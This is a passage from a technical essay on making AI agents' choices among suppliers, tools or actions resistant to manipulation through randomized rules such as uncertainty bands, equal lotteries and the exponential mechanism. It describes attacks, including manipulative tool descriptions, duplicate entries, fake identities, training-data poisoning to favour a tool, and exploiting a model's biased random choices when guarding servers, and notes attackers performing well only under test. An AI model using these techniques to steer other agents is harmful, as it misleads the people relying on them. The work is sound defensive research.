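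### Attacks on the edge of the band

Under the fixed-distance rule, the limit here is 0.75, so the options at 0.80 and 0.76 each have a 1/2 chance and the one at 0.72 has none. If an attacker raises the third option to 0.76, it enters the draw and its chance rises from 0 to 1/3. A smaller increase also works if it takes the option past 0.75. For an option at 0.749, an increase of 0.002 is enough.

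Under the lottery, the jump that makes near ties easy to exploit still exists, but at the edge of the band instead of the point where two scores are equal. In this example the jump is also smaller, since the attacker gains a third of the draws instead of all of them. However, this particular push would have failed under the highest-score rule, because an extra 0.002 is not enough for an option 0.05 behind the leader to win.

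An attacker whose option is already in the lottery can try to push the others out. Suppose the five suppliers all score 0.75. Under the highest-score rule, the fifth needs a lead of 0.001 to win every order. Under the fixed-distance rule, a lead of 0.049 leaves its chance at 20 per cent, but a lead of 0.051 excludes all four rivals and raises it to 100 per cent. The lottery therefore makes the lead needed to win every order about fifty times larger, which helps if descriptions can move a score by 0.01 but not if they can move it by 0.10.

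A wider band makes it harder for a supplier to exclude rivals by raising its own score, but it also makes it easier for worse options to enter the draw. A minimum standard that doesn't depend on the scores prevents this kind of exclusion entirely. If all five suppliers meet a standard of 0.70, the fifth can raise its own score by any amount without changing anyone's odds. But the buyer can then no longer favour a supplier that really is much better.

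Rules based on intervals also let an attacker gain from vagueness. An offer scored at 0.66 with a margin of 0.05 can be worth at most 0.71, so it doesn't overlap an option at 0.80 with the same margin. If the supplier leaves out details and the margin grows to 0.10, the offer could be worth 0.76, and MERIT gives it the same chance as the best option. The agent could also require the bottom of each interval to meet a minimum, but this would shut out honest newcomers about whom little is known.

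### Extra copies

With five suppliers in an equal lottery, each has a 20 per cent chance. If one supplier lists the same part under four more names, it holds five of the nine entries and wins 56 per cent of the orders. With 36 entries against four rivals, it would win 90 per cent. No band can keep the copies out, because they score the same as the original.

Entering copies of an option can improve its chances in a lottery, but gains little or nothing under the highest-score rule, since a copy of the second-best option is still second best. Goldberg and colleagues touch on this weakness of lotteries when they consider grants of different sizes, where MERIT could enter a request for three units of money as three identical copies. They warn that this would give applicants a reason to misstate their costs.

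The embarrassed user could do something similar without pretending to be several people. The user might suggest that the assistant tell them first, wait until they have reread the report, or let them pass on the correction themselves. If the assistant enters each suggestion separately, the draw contains three options for confidentiality and one for candour, so confidentiality has a 75 per cent chance of being chosen.

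### Duplicate registrations in the H-1B lottery

This problem has occurred on a large scale in the US H-1B visa program, which lets employers hire foreign workers temporarily in specialized occupations. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Demand exceeds these limits, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery. Since 2020, employers have entered it by submitting a short electronic registration for each worker they want to hire.

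In the H-1B lottery, the agency at first drew registrations rather than people, and any number of employers could register the same person. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) explains that this gave people with several registrations a significantly higher chance of selection and reduced everybody else's. If each registration had a one-in-four chance, a person with five would have about a 76 per cent chance of being selected. The National Law Review reports, from DHS figures, that the number of people with at least five registrations rose from 700 in the lottery for fiscal year 2021 to 9,155 two years later, and that one person had more than 83.

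Some of these people had several real job offers. But USCIS suspected that some employers were working together to register the same worker, and it referred cases for criminal prosecution.

Since the lottery for fiscal year 2025, the agency has drawn people instead of registrations. Each person enters once, and if they are selected, every employer that registered them may apply for the visa. Each registration must include a valid passport or travel document number, and nobody may be registered under more than one. If the details don't match, the agency can reject the registrations or revoke the visa petition.

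The effect was immediate. The totals in the table come from USCIS. Faegre Drinker's *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead* reports the agency's figures for people with several registrations.

| Fiscal year | Unit drawn | Eligible registrations | For people with several registrations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Registration | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
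| 2025 | Person | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | Person | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

Falling demand can't explain the first drop. According to USCIS (2024), the number of people registered hardly changed, from about 446,000 to about 442,000, while the average number of registrations per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. The agency mainly credits the new selection method, but it had also investigated fraud in the two previous lotteries, and fear of prosecution may have deterred some employers.

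Later falls in eligible registrations are harder to interpret. Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* reports another drop, to 211,600 for fiscal year 2027. By then the registration fee had risen from $10 to $215, and the government had imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for workers abroad. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data And The Impact Of The $100,000 Fee* suggests that both changes made employers more selective.

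The odds in the 2027 lottery were also no longer equal. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2025), each person gets one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same occupation and area. Registering someone twice doesn't add entries, but offering a higher wage can, as the government intends. Employers might also try to misdescribe the job, and public commenters on the rule raised the possible manipulation of wages, occupation codes and job locations.

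### One entry per source

The simplest fix is to count sources instead of entries. The purchasing agent can draw a supplier first, then choose among that supplier's offers, so five listings from one firm share a single 20 per cent chance. As with the visa lottery, this works without proof that anyone meant to cheat. DHS had proposed banning related companies from registering the same worker, but left the ban out of its 2024 rule, partly because extra registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances.

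The repair depends on reliable identities. A government can ask for a passport, although even DHS had to accept other travel documents for refugees and stateless people. But a tool marketplace may let anyone open a new account in minutes, which could make it vulnerable to a Sybil attack, the use of many false identities.

The agent needs to know who owns each supplier, or who gets paid. Merging entries that look alike is not a substitute for this, because five honest suppliers of the same standard part also look alike.

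Charging for entry can help deter duplicate entries when identities are cheap to create. If a supplier has four rivals, a second entry raises its chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent, a third to 43, a fourth to 50 and a fifth to 56. Each extra copy adds less, so a fee that doesn't deter the first copy may still deter the fourth. But if a supplier pays once and then takes part in a thousand draws, even an expensive identity may be worth buying. Visa registrations avoid this problem because employers pay again each year.

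When values conflict, the assistant has to count outcomes. The user's three suggestions all mean that the user hears about the error before the colleague does, so they should share one entry. Before reading anyone's proposals, the assistant could set the list by asking who will know what, and when. This still requires judgement, since letting the user pass on the correction within five minutes may differ enough from an indefinite delay to deserve its own entry.

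### Evidence the attacker did not write

Attacks on the edge of the band work by changing an option's score, so an agent can weaken them by admitting options on evidence that the attacker does not control. It could judge suppliers on delivery records and independent inspections, and tools by running them all on the same test requests. The names and descriptions that providers write, which had a large effect in the ToolTweak experiments, would then not affect which options enter the draw.

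This evidence costs money and is often limited. A new supplier has no delivery record, and a tool's popularity may reflect earlier manipulation. Attackers can also turn to forging reviews or performing well only when they suspect a test.

A lottery spares the agent from having to sort framing from evidence, and the repair also gives up part of that convenience. Sorting statements by author is easier than sorting them by relevance, but it can exclude true statements. For example, the assistant's user may be the only person who knows that the colleague has already left the office. The assistant could keep the scores it gave before the message arrived and change them only for facts it can check, for instance in the colleague's calendar. But then a true and important fact that nobody else can confirm would have no effect.

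### A randomly placed edge

An agent can also choose the width of the band at random, so that an option's chance of entering rises gradually with its score. Suppose it draws the width for each decision between 0.04 and 0.08, with every value equally likely. The options at 0.80 and 0.76 always enter. A third option almost never enters if it scores 0.72. At 0.74 it enters half the time and wins a sixth of the draws, and at 0.76 it always enters and wins a third.

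Raising an option's score from 0.749 to 0.751 adds 33 percentage points to its chance of being chosen under the fixed edge, but only 1.7 under the random edge. Randomizing the edge also protects against exclusion. When two options compete, a lead of 0.06 gives the leader a 75 per cent chance, instead of the 100 per cent it would have with a fixed band of 0.05. Odds that rise smoothly with the score can produce much the same effect without a second random number.

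An attacker who can make the full push from 0.72 to 0.76 still gains a third of the draws, as before. The random edge only means that the attacker must push further for each part of the gain. It also gives weak manipulators a small reward for any push within the range, where a fixed edge would often give them none.

The agent must draw a new width for each decision, after everyone has submitted their descriptions. A supplier that could try hundreds of descriptions against a fixed width would soon find the cutoff for entering the draw.

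## Setting the odds to limit an attacker's influence

Once an option is in the lottery, the rule for setting the odds determines how much an attacker gains by raising its score further. If every option in the lottery has equal odds, the attacker gains nothing until the increase is large enough to exclude a rival from the draw. If the odds rise smoothly with the score, any increase helps the attacker, but a small one helps only a little.

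### Equal odds among interchangeable tools

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested equal odds on language-model agents that choose among real software tools. The researchers assembled the ten groups of five interchangeable marketplace tools that the ToolTweak experiments also used. They used GPT-4 to help remove tools that didn't belong and to write 100 requests for each group, then checked by hand that the requests favoured no provider.

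Each model handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. This gave 500 choices per group. To measure bias, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each tool's share of the choices with an equal share:

*δ* = ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*P*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1/*K*|

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of choices that went to tool *i*, and *K* is the number of tools. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. If a model chose one tool 60 per cent of the time and the other four 10 per cent each, *δ* would be 0.4. With five tools, *δ* can't exceed 0.8. They calculated the same figure for positions in the list, then averaged the two.

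| Model | Bias between tools | Bias between positions | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

In most groups, a model either had a clear favourite and was little affected by the order of the options, or had no clear favourite and relied on their order. This fits the idea that position matters most when a model barely distinguishes between the options. All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA tended to favour the same tools, so a provider that loses business from one model is likely to lose it from others too.

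Making the draw outside the model is a more reliable way to get equal odds than making the model more random or hiding the tools' descriptions. Language models choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising it from 0 to 2 in GPT-3.5-turbo lowered the combined bias only from about 0.350 to 0.285. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the tools' names and descriptions with random text, the choices became less equal.

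The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description resembled the request. Promotional words had little consistent effect, although Faghih and colleagues found that one assertive sentence could win most of the choices. These results are compatible because the marketplace descriptions contained ordinary sales language, while the assertive sentence urged the agent to use the tool. With only 50 tools, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect.

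Training data can also make a model favour one tool. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on text full of references to one tool, and that tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. A provider might be able to exploit this by publishing large amounts of text about its own tool.

### Filtering before an equal draw

The remedy in *BiasBusters* separates deciding which tools are suitable from choosing among them. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns those that can do the job. The system then picks one of these at random, with equal odds, and gives the agent only that tool.

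Blankenstein and colleagues tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. The filter's precision was 0.996, meaning that 99.6 per cent of the tools it admitted were suitable. Its recall was 0.886, so it left out about 11 per cent of the suitable tools. It returned exactly the right set for 69 per cent of requests.

These omissions matter most when few tools are suitable. For requests with two suitable tools, the filter never admitted an unsuitable one, but about 46 per cent of the time it returned only one of the two. In those cases the filter determined which tool was used, because the random draw had only one option.

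Even so, the remedy made GPT-4.1 mini choose much more evenly. Its bias between tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108, its bias between positions from 0.422 to 0.079, and the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. Chance alone would produce a bias of about 0.036 in 500 fair draws among five tools, so some of the original bias probably remains. One weather tool still received too few calls, possibly because the model had trouble using it even when no other tool was available.

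The test did not include an attacker, and Blankenstein and colleagues describe the wording differences they study as non-adversarial. The filter reads the same descriptions that influenced the agents, so a provider could claim abilities its tool lacks to get it admitted, or write text that leads the filter to omit its rivals. The precision of 0.996 may not hold against such descriptions. But if the filter admits all five suitable tools, flattering descriptions like those ToolTweak produces can't raise any tool's chance above 20 per cent.

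### The exponential mechanism

Graded odds rise smoothly with the score, so they avoid the jump that equal odds produce at the edge of the band. The standard method is the exponential mechanism. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) introduced it for auctions and other settings where people may lie to get a better result.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a calculation hardly depends on any one person's data. McSherry and Talwar pointed out that it also discourages lying, because people who can barely affect the result have little to gain by misreporting their data. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can change an agent's scores only by a limited amount.

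The mechanism gives option *i*, with score *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, the probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)

The temperature *T* sets how random the choice is. A very low temperature almost reproduces the highest-score rule, and a very high one gives all options nearly equal odds. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, write 1/*T* as *ε*/(2Δ), where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score and *ε* sets the strength of the privacy guarantee.

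Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each score by at most *δ*. The top of the fraction then changes by a factor of at most exp(*δ*/*T*), and so does every term in the sum below it. In the worst case, the top rises while the bottom falls, so no option's probability can change by more than a factor of

exp(2*δ*/*T*)

If the attacker can only raise one score, the bottom can't fall, and the limit is exp(*δ*/*T*).

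When the assistant scores candour at 0.71 and confidentiality at 0.70, a temperature of 0.1 gives candour a 52.5 per cent chance of being chosen. After the warm message raises confidentiality to 0.74, that chance falls to 42.6 per cent. The exponential mechanism therefore changes the probability by about 10 percentage points, whereas the highest-score rule would have reversed the decision.

This is almost the largest change the message could have caused. Under the exponential mechanism, raising one option's score by *δ* adds at most 25*δ*/*T* percentage points to its chance of being chosen, however many other options there are. For an increase of 0.04 and a temperature of 0.1, the limit is 10 points.

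### The cost in quality

The mechanism sometimes picks a lower-scoring option, but Dwork and Roth prove that large losses are unlikely. Let *n* be the number of options. Each option that scores *c* or less has a weight of at most exp(*c*/*T*), so together these options have a weight of at most *n* exp(*c*/*T*). The best option alone has a weight of exp(*s*<sub>max</sub>/*T*). The chance of picking an option that scores *c* or less is therefore at most *n* exp((*c* − *s*<sub>max</sub>)/*T*). So, for any *t* ≥ 0, the chosen option scores at least *T*(ln *n* + *t*) below the best with probability at most exp(−*t*).

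With two options, a temperature of 0.1 and *t* = 3, the assistant has at most a 5 per cent chance of losing 0.37 or more. That is a weak guarantee for scores between 0 and 1, but the bound is loose when there are few options. With two options at this temperature, the average loss is at most 0.028, reached when their scores differ by about 0.13. In the assistant's original case, the average loss is just under 0.005, slightly less than with equal odds.

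Bad options still have a small chance of being chosen. Suppose the assistant also considers emailing the draft to the whole company and scores this at 0.20. At a temperature of 0.1, it would choose that option about 0.3 per cent of the time. These small chances add up, so if the assistant generated 100 different options that each scored 0.20, it would pick one of them about 24 per cent of the time.

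The agent must therefore remove unacceptable options before the draw, without relying on scores that an attacker can change. Dwork and Roth make a similar point about auctions, where the list of possible prices must not depend on the bids. If it did, a small change in one bid could raise a price's probability from zero to above zero, and no limit on the factor by which probabilities change would hold. A fixed rule against sending private drafts to the whole company would meet this condition.

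### Choosing the temperature

The table shows how the temperature affects the assistant's choices. The first two columns of percentages give the chance, before and after the message, that it tells the user first. The next gives the chance that it correctly tells the colleague when urgent new evidence puts candour ahead 0.90 to 0.70. The last gives the chance that it emails the whole company if nobody removes that option from the original choice.

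| Rule | User first, before message | User first, after message | Candour, when ahead by 0.20 | Email to whole company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-score rule | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| *T* = 0.01 | 26.9% | 95.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| *T* = 0.05 | 45.0% | 64.6% | 98.2% | 0.002% |
| *T* = 0.1 | 47.5% | 57.4% | 88.1% | 0.3% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 49.5% | 51.5% | 59.9% | 15.4% |
| Equal odds for all options | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

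At a temperature of 0.1, the assistant ignores the urgent evidence about 12 per cent of the time, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to limit the effect of one message. The assistant could instead use graded odds only within an uncertainty band of 0.05 and keep the highest-score rule for clear leads. At the edge of the band, however, a trailing option's chance against one rival would still jump from zero to about 38 per cent at this temperature, compared with 50 per cent under equal odds.

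Lowering the temperature to 0.02 would reduce that jump to about 8 per cent, but the warm message would then raise the chance of telling the user first from 38 to 82 per cent. No temperature makes the odds insensitive both at the edge of the band and near a tie.

### Equal odds against graded odds

Which kind of odds works better depends largely on how much the attacker changes a score. Suppose five suppliers all score 0.75 and one raises its own score. The table shows that supplier's chance of winning each order under three rules. The equal lottery uses a band of 0.05, and the graded lottery includes all five suppliers at a temperature of 0.1.

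| Lead | Highest-score rule | Equal odds | Graded odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20% | 20.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 20% | 27.2% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 31.3% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 40.5% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 64.9% |

Equal odds are better against pushes that stay inside the band, and graded odds are better against larger ones. But graded odds also limit a supplier with a real lead of 0.20 to 64.9 per cent of the orders. Equal odds are the better choice if the designer knows that wording rarely moves a score by more than the agent's error. The tool experiments did not measure how far wording moves scores.

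Graded odds also let attackers learn which descriptions work better. Under equal odds, a supplier whose score stays inside the band gets the same sales whatever it writes, so testing different descriptions is useless. Under graded odds, a better description sells slightly more. The signal is weak at first. A supplier would need roughly 4,700 requests for each of two descriptions to detect an improvement of 0.01 with reasonable confidence, but a large supplier could collect that many.

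Honest improvements have the same small effect as manipulation. Pai and Roth (2018) describe this in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* as a drawback of using differential privacy to encourage truthfulness. When nobody can affect the result much, every strategy, including telling the truth, is nearly as good as the best one. A supplier then has as little reason to write an accurate description as to lie.

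One solution is to make people bear the consequences of what they report. In one example, buyers state the most they would pay for a piece of software, and the seller picks a single price at random, favouring prices that would bring in more revenue. If the statements are binding, a buyer who exaggerates may have to pay more than the software is worth to them. A purchasing agent could similarly write a supplier's claims about quality and delivery into the contract.

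Pai and Roth also explain that the guarantee covers groups. If one person can change any probability by a factor of at most exp(*ε*), then *k* people acting together can change it by a factor of at most exp(*kε*). The general limit is useful when each person has a tiny effect, as in an auction with thousands of buyers. It gives less protection against a supplier that writes its own description, because the supplier can move its own score much further than one buyer among thousands can move the revenue.

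### Permute-and-flip

*Permute-and-Flip* (McKenna and Sheldon, 2020) proposes a refinement that picks poor options less often. The agent shuffles the options and, for each in turn, tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability exp((*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>max</sub>)/*T*). It takes the first option whose coin lands heads. The best option's coin always lands heads, so the process always ends with a choice.

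The exponential mechanism gives the same odds as a version of permute-and-flip that returns rejected options to the shuffle. Permute-and-flip itself discards rejected options, which are more likely to be poor ones. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves that an agent can get the same odds as permute-and-flip by adding a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution to each score, then choosing the option with the highest total.

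McKenna and Sheldon prove that permute-and-flip never has a larger average loss than the exponential mechanism at the same temperature, and that its loss can be as little as half as large. They also calculated the losses for finding the most common or the middle value among 1,024 candidates in five real datasets. Permute-and-flip came close to halving the loss at the settings that gave reasonably accurate answers. Both methods limit the change in any probability to the same factor, exp(2*δ*/*T*).

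Although both mechanisms have the same limit, a message can shift the choice more under permute-and-flip when the options are nearly equal. With two options whose scores differ by *g*, permute-and-flip picks the lower one with probability ½ exp(−*g*/*T*). At a temperature of 0.1, the message raises the probability that the assistant tells the user first from 45.2 to 63.0 per cent. This is an increase of almost 18 percentage points, compared with 10 under the exponential mechanism.

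Doubling permute-and-flip's temperature to 0.2 brings the effect of the message back to about 9 points. But it then ignores the urgent evidence for candour about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the exponential mechanism at 0.1. For limiting an attacker's influence on close choices between two options, the exponential mechanism does better on these figures. Permute-and-flip is more useful for avoiding clearly worse options. At a temperature of 0.1, it reduces the chance of emailing the whole company from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, which is still too high for an unacceptable action.

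Munilla Garrido and Matthes (2022), in *Exponential Randomized Response*, propose a different method that they report can reduce losses by much more than half in fairly common situations but does worse in some unusual ones. They recommend it only to people who can accept those cases. McKenna and Sheldon consider methods that treat options symmetrically and respond sensibly to higher scores. They prove that, at least for scores on a regular grid, any such method that beats permute-and-flip on one set of scores, with the same privacy guarantee, must do worse on another.

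Permute-and-flip can also be used to choose each word a language model produces. The model scores every possible next word, and a procedure called a decoder uses those scores to pick one. Ordinary sampling is the exponential mechanism applied to words. In a later paper also called *Permute-and-Flip*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) replaced ordinary sampling with permute-and-flip. They report that the resulting text was significantly more predictable to a language model, a common measure of quality, with the same limit on how far small changes to the scores can alter the odds.

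They also note that this limit doesn't hold for two popular decoders, which sample only from the highest-scoring words. Because the cutoff depends on the scores, a tiny change can move a word across it, just as a tiny change can move an option across the edge of an uncertainty band.

To get stated odds among its options, an agent should score the options first and then make one draw among them, because using such a decoder doesn't set those odds by itself. The decoder's guarantee covers one word at a time, and the possible changes multiply over a long answer. If a message can change each word's probability by a factor of up to 1.1, it could change the probability of a particular 20-word answer by a factor of up to 6.7. The model may also settle on an option while it reasons, well before it writes the word that names it.

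### Randomized voting rules

Some agents combine rankings from several sources, such as human reviewers or separate scoring models. An attacker who controls one source can misreport its ranking, just as a voter may back a second choice to keep out a third. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that voters can sometimes gain by such misreporting in every significant voting system that doesn't involve chance.

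Randomization lets more voting rules resist manipulation, but few of them are attractive. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings into odds. He called a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, and proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over two simple kinds of rule: those in which only one voter can affect the result, and those in which only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

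An agent with five reviewers could draw one reviewer at random and take that reviewer's favourite option. An attacker who controls one reviewer then gets the option they want at least 20 per cent of the time, but can't improve on this by misreporting. Alternatively, the agent could draw two options at random and let the reviewers vote between them. This is also strategy-proof, but if the agent draws two poor options, one of them must win even if every reviewer prefers a third.

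Gibbard's theorem shows that the only strategy-proof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one are lotteries over dictators, in which chance picks one voter to decide. These rules can miss good compromises. If all five reviewers have different favourites but share a second choice, the rule will never pick it. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* summarizes the theorem as implying a choice between indecisive and unfair rules.

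Using a lottery only for near-equal options creates a further problem because it limits the role of chance. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule which limits the role of chance and respects unanimous preferences is either open to manipulation or dictatorial. The theorem concerns voters' rankings, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent with a single set of scores. But it suggests that when an agent combines several sources, a lottery for close cases may not remove every incentive to misreport.

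Strategy-proofness also protects only against sources that misreport their own views. If the assistant used five scoring models and picked one at random to decide, the warm message could still influence all five, because each would read it. The exponential mechanism does not rule out all gains from manipulation, but its limit on an attacker's influence holds even when the attacker changes every score, provided that no score changes by more than *δ*.

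Random tie-breaking can make a successful manipulation harder to work out. In *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* (2011), Svetlana Obraztsova and Edith Elkind studied how hard it is for one voter, who knows all the other votes, to find the ballot with the best expected result when a fair draw settles ties. Their earlier work with Noam Hazon had found fast methods for rules that award points by rank. For Copeland and maximin, two rules that compare options in pairs, the general problem is computationally hard, although it is easy when a fixed order breaks ties.

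Computational hardness gives little protection to an agent with a short list of options, because it describes how the work grows as the number of options increases. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so an attacker who knows the other submitted rankings can calculate the result of submitting each of the 120 and choose the best.

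## Making the draw and resisting repeated attempts

Once an agent has settled the entries and their odds, the simplest way to make the draw is to tell the language model to pick an option at random with those odds. Chance plays a part in how language models generate text, but in experiments their choices rarely follow the odds in their instructions.

### Why a model's own choice is not a fair lottery

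A random number generator outside the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), but the probabilities it uses come from the model's training. An instruction to choose heads half the time works only if the model responds by giving the answer "heads" a probability of one half.

Most models can't make a random draw. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models by asking for random numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that a model can describe a distribution accurately and still give nearly the same answer every time it samples from it. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than the base models they came from.

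Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same contrast in the token probabilities. When asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base version of the small model OLMo3 gave every digit a probability between 5.7 and 13.6 per cent. The version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent. None of the temperature settings they tried produced fair draws.

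They also showed how an attacker could exploit such a bias. A model guards four servers and inspects one on each request, while an attacker who has watched its past choices chooses one to attack. The best defence is to inspect each server with equal probability, which lets the attacker succeed 75 per cent of the time. The instructions told the model to do this. Over 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server 70 per cent of the time and another only 0.1 per cent, so an attacker who chose the neglected server would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the same strategy would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time.

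The order and wording of the options also affect these choices, which restores the influence the lottery was supposed to remove. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When "up" and "down" came first in the list, the models favoured "left" and "right".

Even the wording of the odds affects how closely a model's draws match them. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different odds, 100 times each. When the instruction gave only the probability of a 1, the results missed the stated odds by an average of 25 percentage points. One wording that gave both probabilities halved this error. The best wording varied from model to model.

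### Foster's two experiments

An agent that randomizes has to choose suitable odds and then act on them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these two abilities separately in six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

The first experiment used an uneven version of matching pennies, played without real money. The table shows the prizes for the row player and then the column player, in multiples of a base amount.

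| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set *k*, the row player's payoff when the players choose top and left, to 2, 4 or 8. If the row player chooses top with probability *p*, the column player expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from right. These are equal only when *p* is one half. If the column player chooses left with probability *q*, the row player expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from bottom, which are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. Raising *k* should therefore leave the row player's odds unchanged and make the column player choose left less often.

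The models did not play this way. At *k* = 8, with reasoning switched on, they chose top as the row player in 95 to 99.7 per cent of games, compared with 96 per cent for people in an earlier study. Many of the models got the theory right. In every reply that Foster sampled from Gemma and Qwen, the model calculated the correct odds and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

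At *k* = 2 the prizes are symmetrical, so neither action has an advantage. In all 1,440 games as the row player, Gemma chose whichever action the instructions listed first. The other five models did so at least 96 per cent of the time. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so each was chosen close to 50 per cent of the time overall, as if by a fair coin. But anyone who set the order could have controlled almost every choice.

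The second experiment had no opponent. The instructions named an option and the probability, from 1 to 99 per cent, with which the model should choose it. With reasoning on and unequal odds, all six models chose the more likely option almost every time. An option with a one-in-three chance was chosen 0 to 4 per cent of the time. At even odds, the named option's share ranged from 51 per cent for Gemini to 90 per cent for Nemotron. Gemini's 51 per cent was an average of 35 per cent when the named option came first and 67 per cent when it came second.

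Five of the models came close to an even split when shown their own earlier choices, but they did so by alternating. They switched options between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin. An attacker who knew the last choice could usually have predicted the next.

Foster then offered the models an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error in following the stated odds, in percentage points, and how often the models used the tool in the game when *k* was 4 or 8. The last two columns show how much an informed opponent could gain, as a percentage of what it would earn if both sides played the correct odds. Foster measured this by finding the opponent's best action from half of the model's replies and testing it on the other half.

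| Model | Error, no tool | Error, with tool | Used tool in game | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
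| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, every model followed the stated odds about as closely as a perfect lottery would have. Chance alone would produce an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, which made more choices.

The game was harder because the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomize. At *k* = 2, all six used the tool in at least 96 per cent of decisions. When the prize for top grew, some stopped. Gemma's use fell from 98 to 7 per cent, and it kept choosing top nearly every time. Nemotron kept using the tool but with the wrong odds. As the column player at *k* = 8, it chose left about 31 per cent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 per cent, so its opponent stood to gain more than any other model's opponent did. The gains left to opponents of Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish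 from zero.

Foster concludes that a user who knows the right odds should both supply the tool and state the odds. The results for *k* = 2 are encouraging for near-equal options, since the models nearly always used the tool when they had no favourite. But a persuasive message might give a model a favourite, and the model might then skip the tool when the lottery is most needed.

### Randomness from generated text

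Misaki and Akiba (2025) tried to get fair choices without any tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, they tell the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose. To pick one of five suppliers, for example, the model could add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by five and use the remainder.

Adding many characters together can cancel out their individual biases. Suppose the characters are independent of one another and the number of options *M* is prime. Let *d*<sub>*i*</sub> be the total variation distance between equal odds and the remainders that character *i* gives. The distance for the final choice is then at most

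(√(*M* − 1)/2) · Π<sub>*i*</sub> 2*d*<sub>*i*</sub>

If there are two options and each character's code is even 70 per cent of the time, each *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.2. Using one character would miss equal odds by 20 percentage points, but using ten would miss by about 0.005 percentage points.

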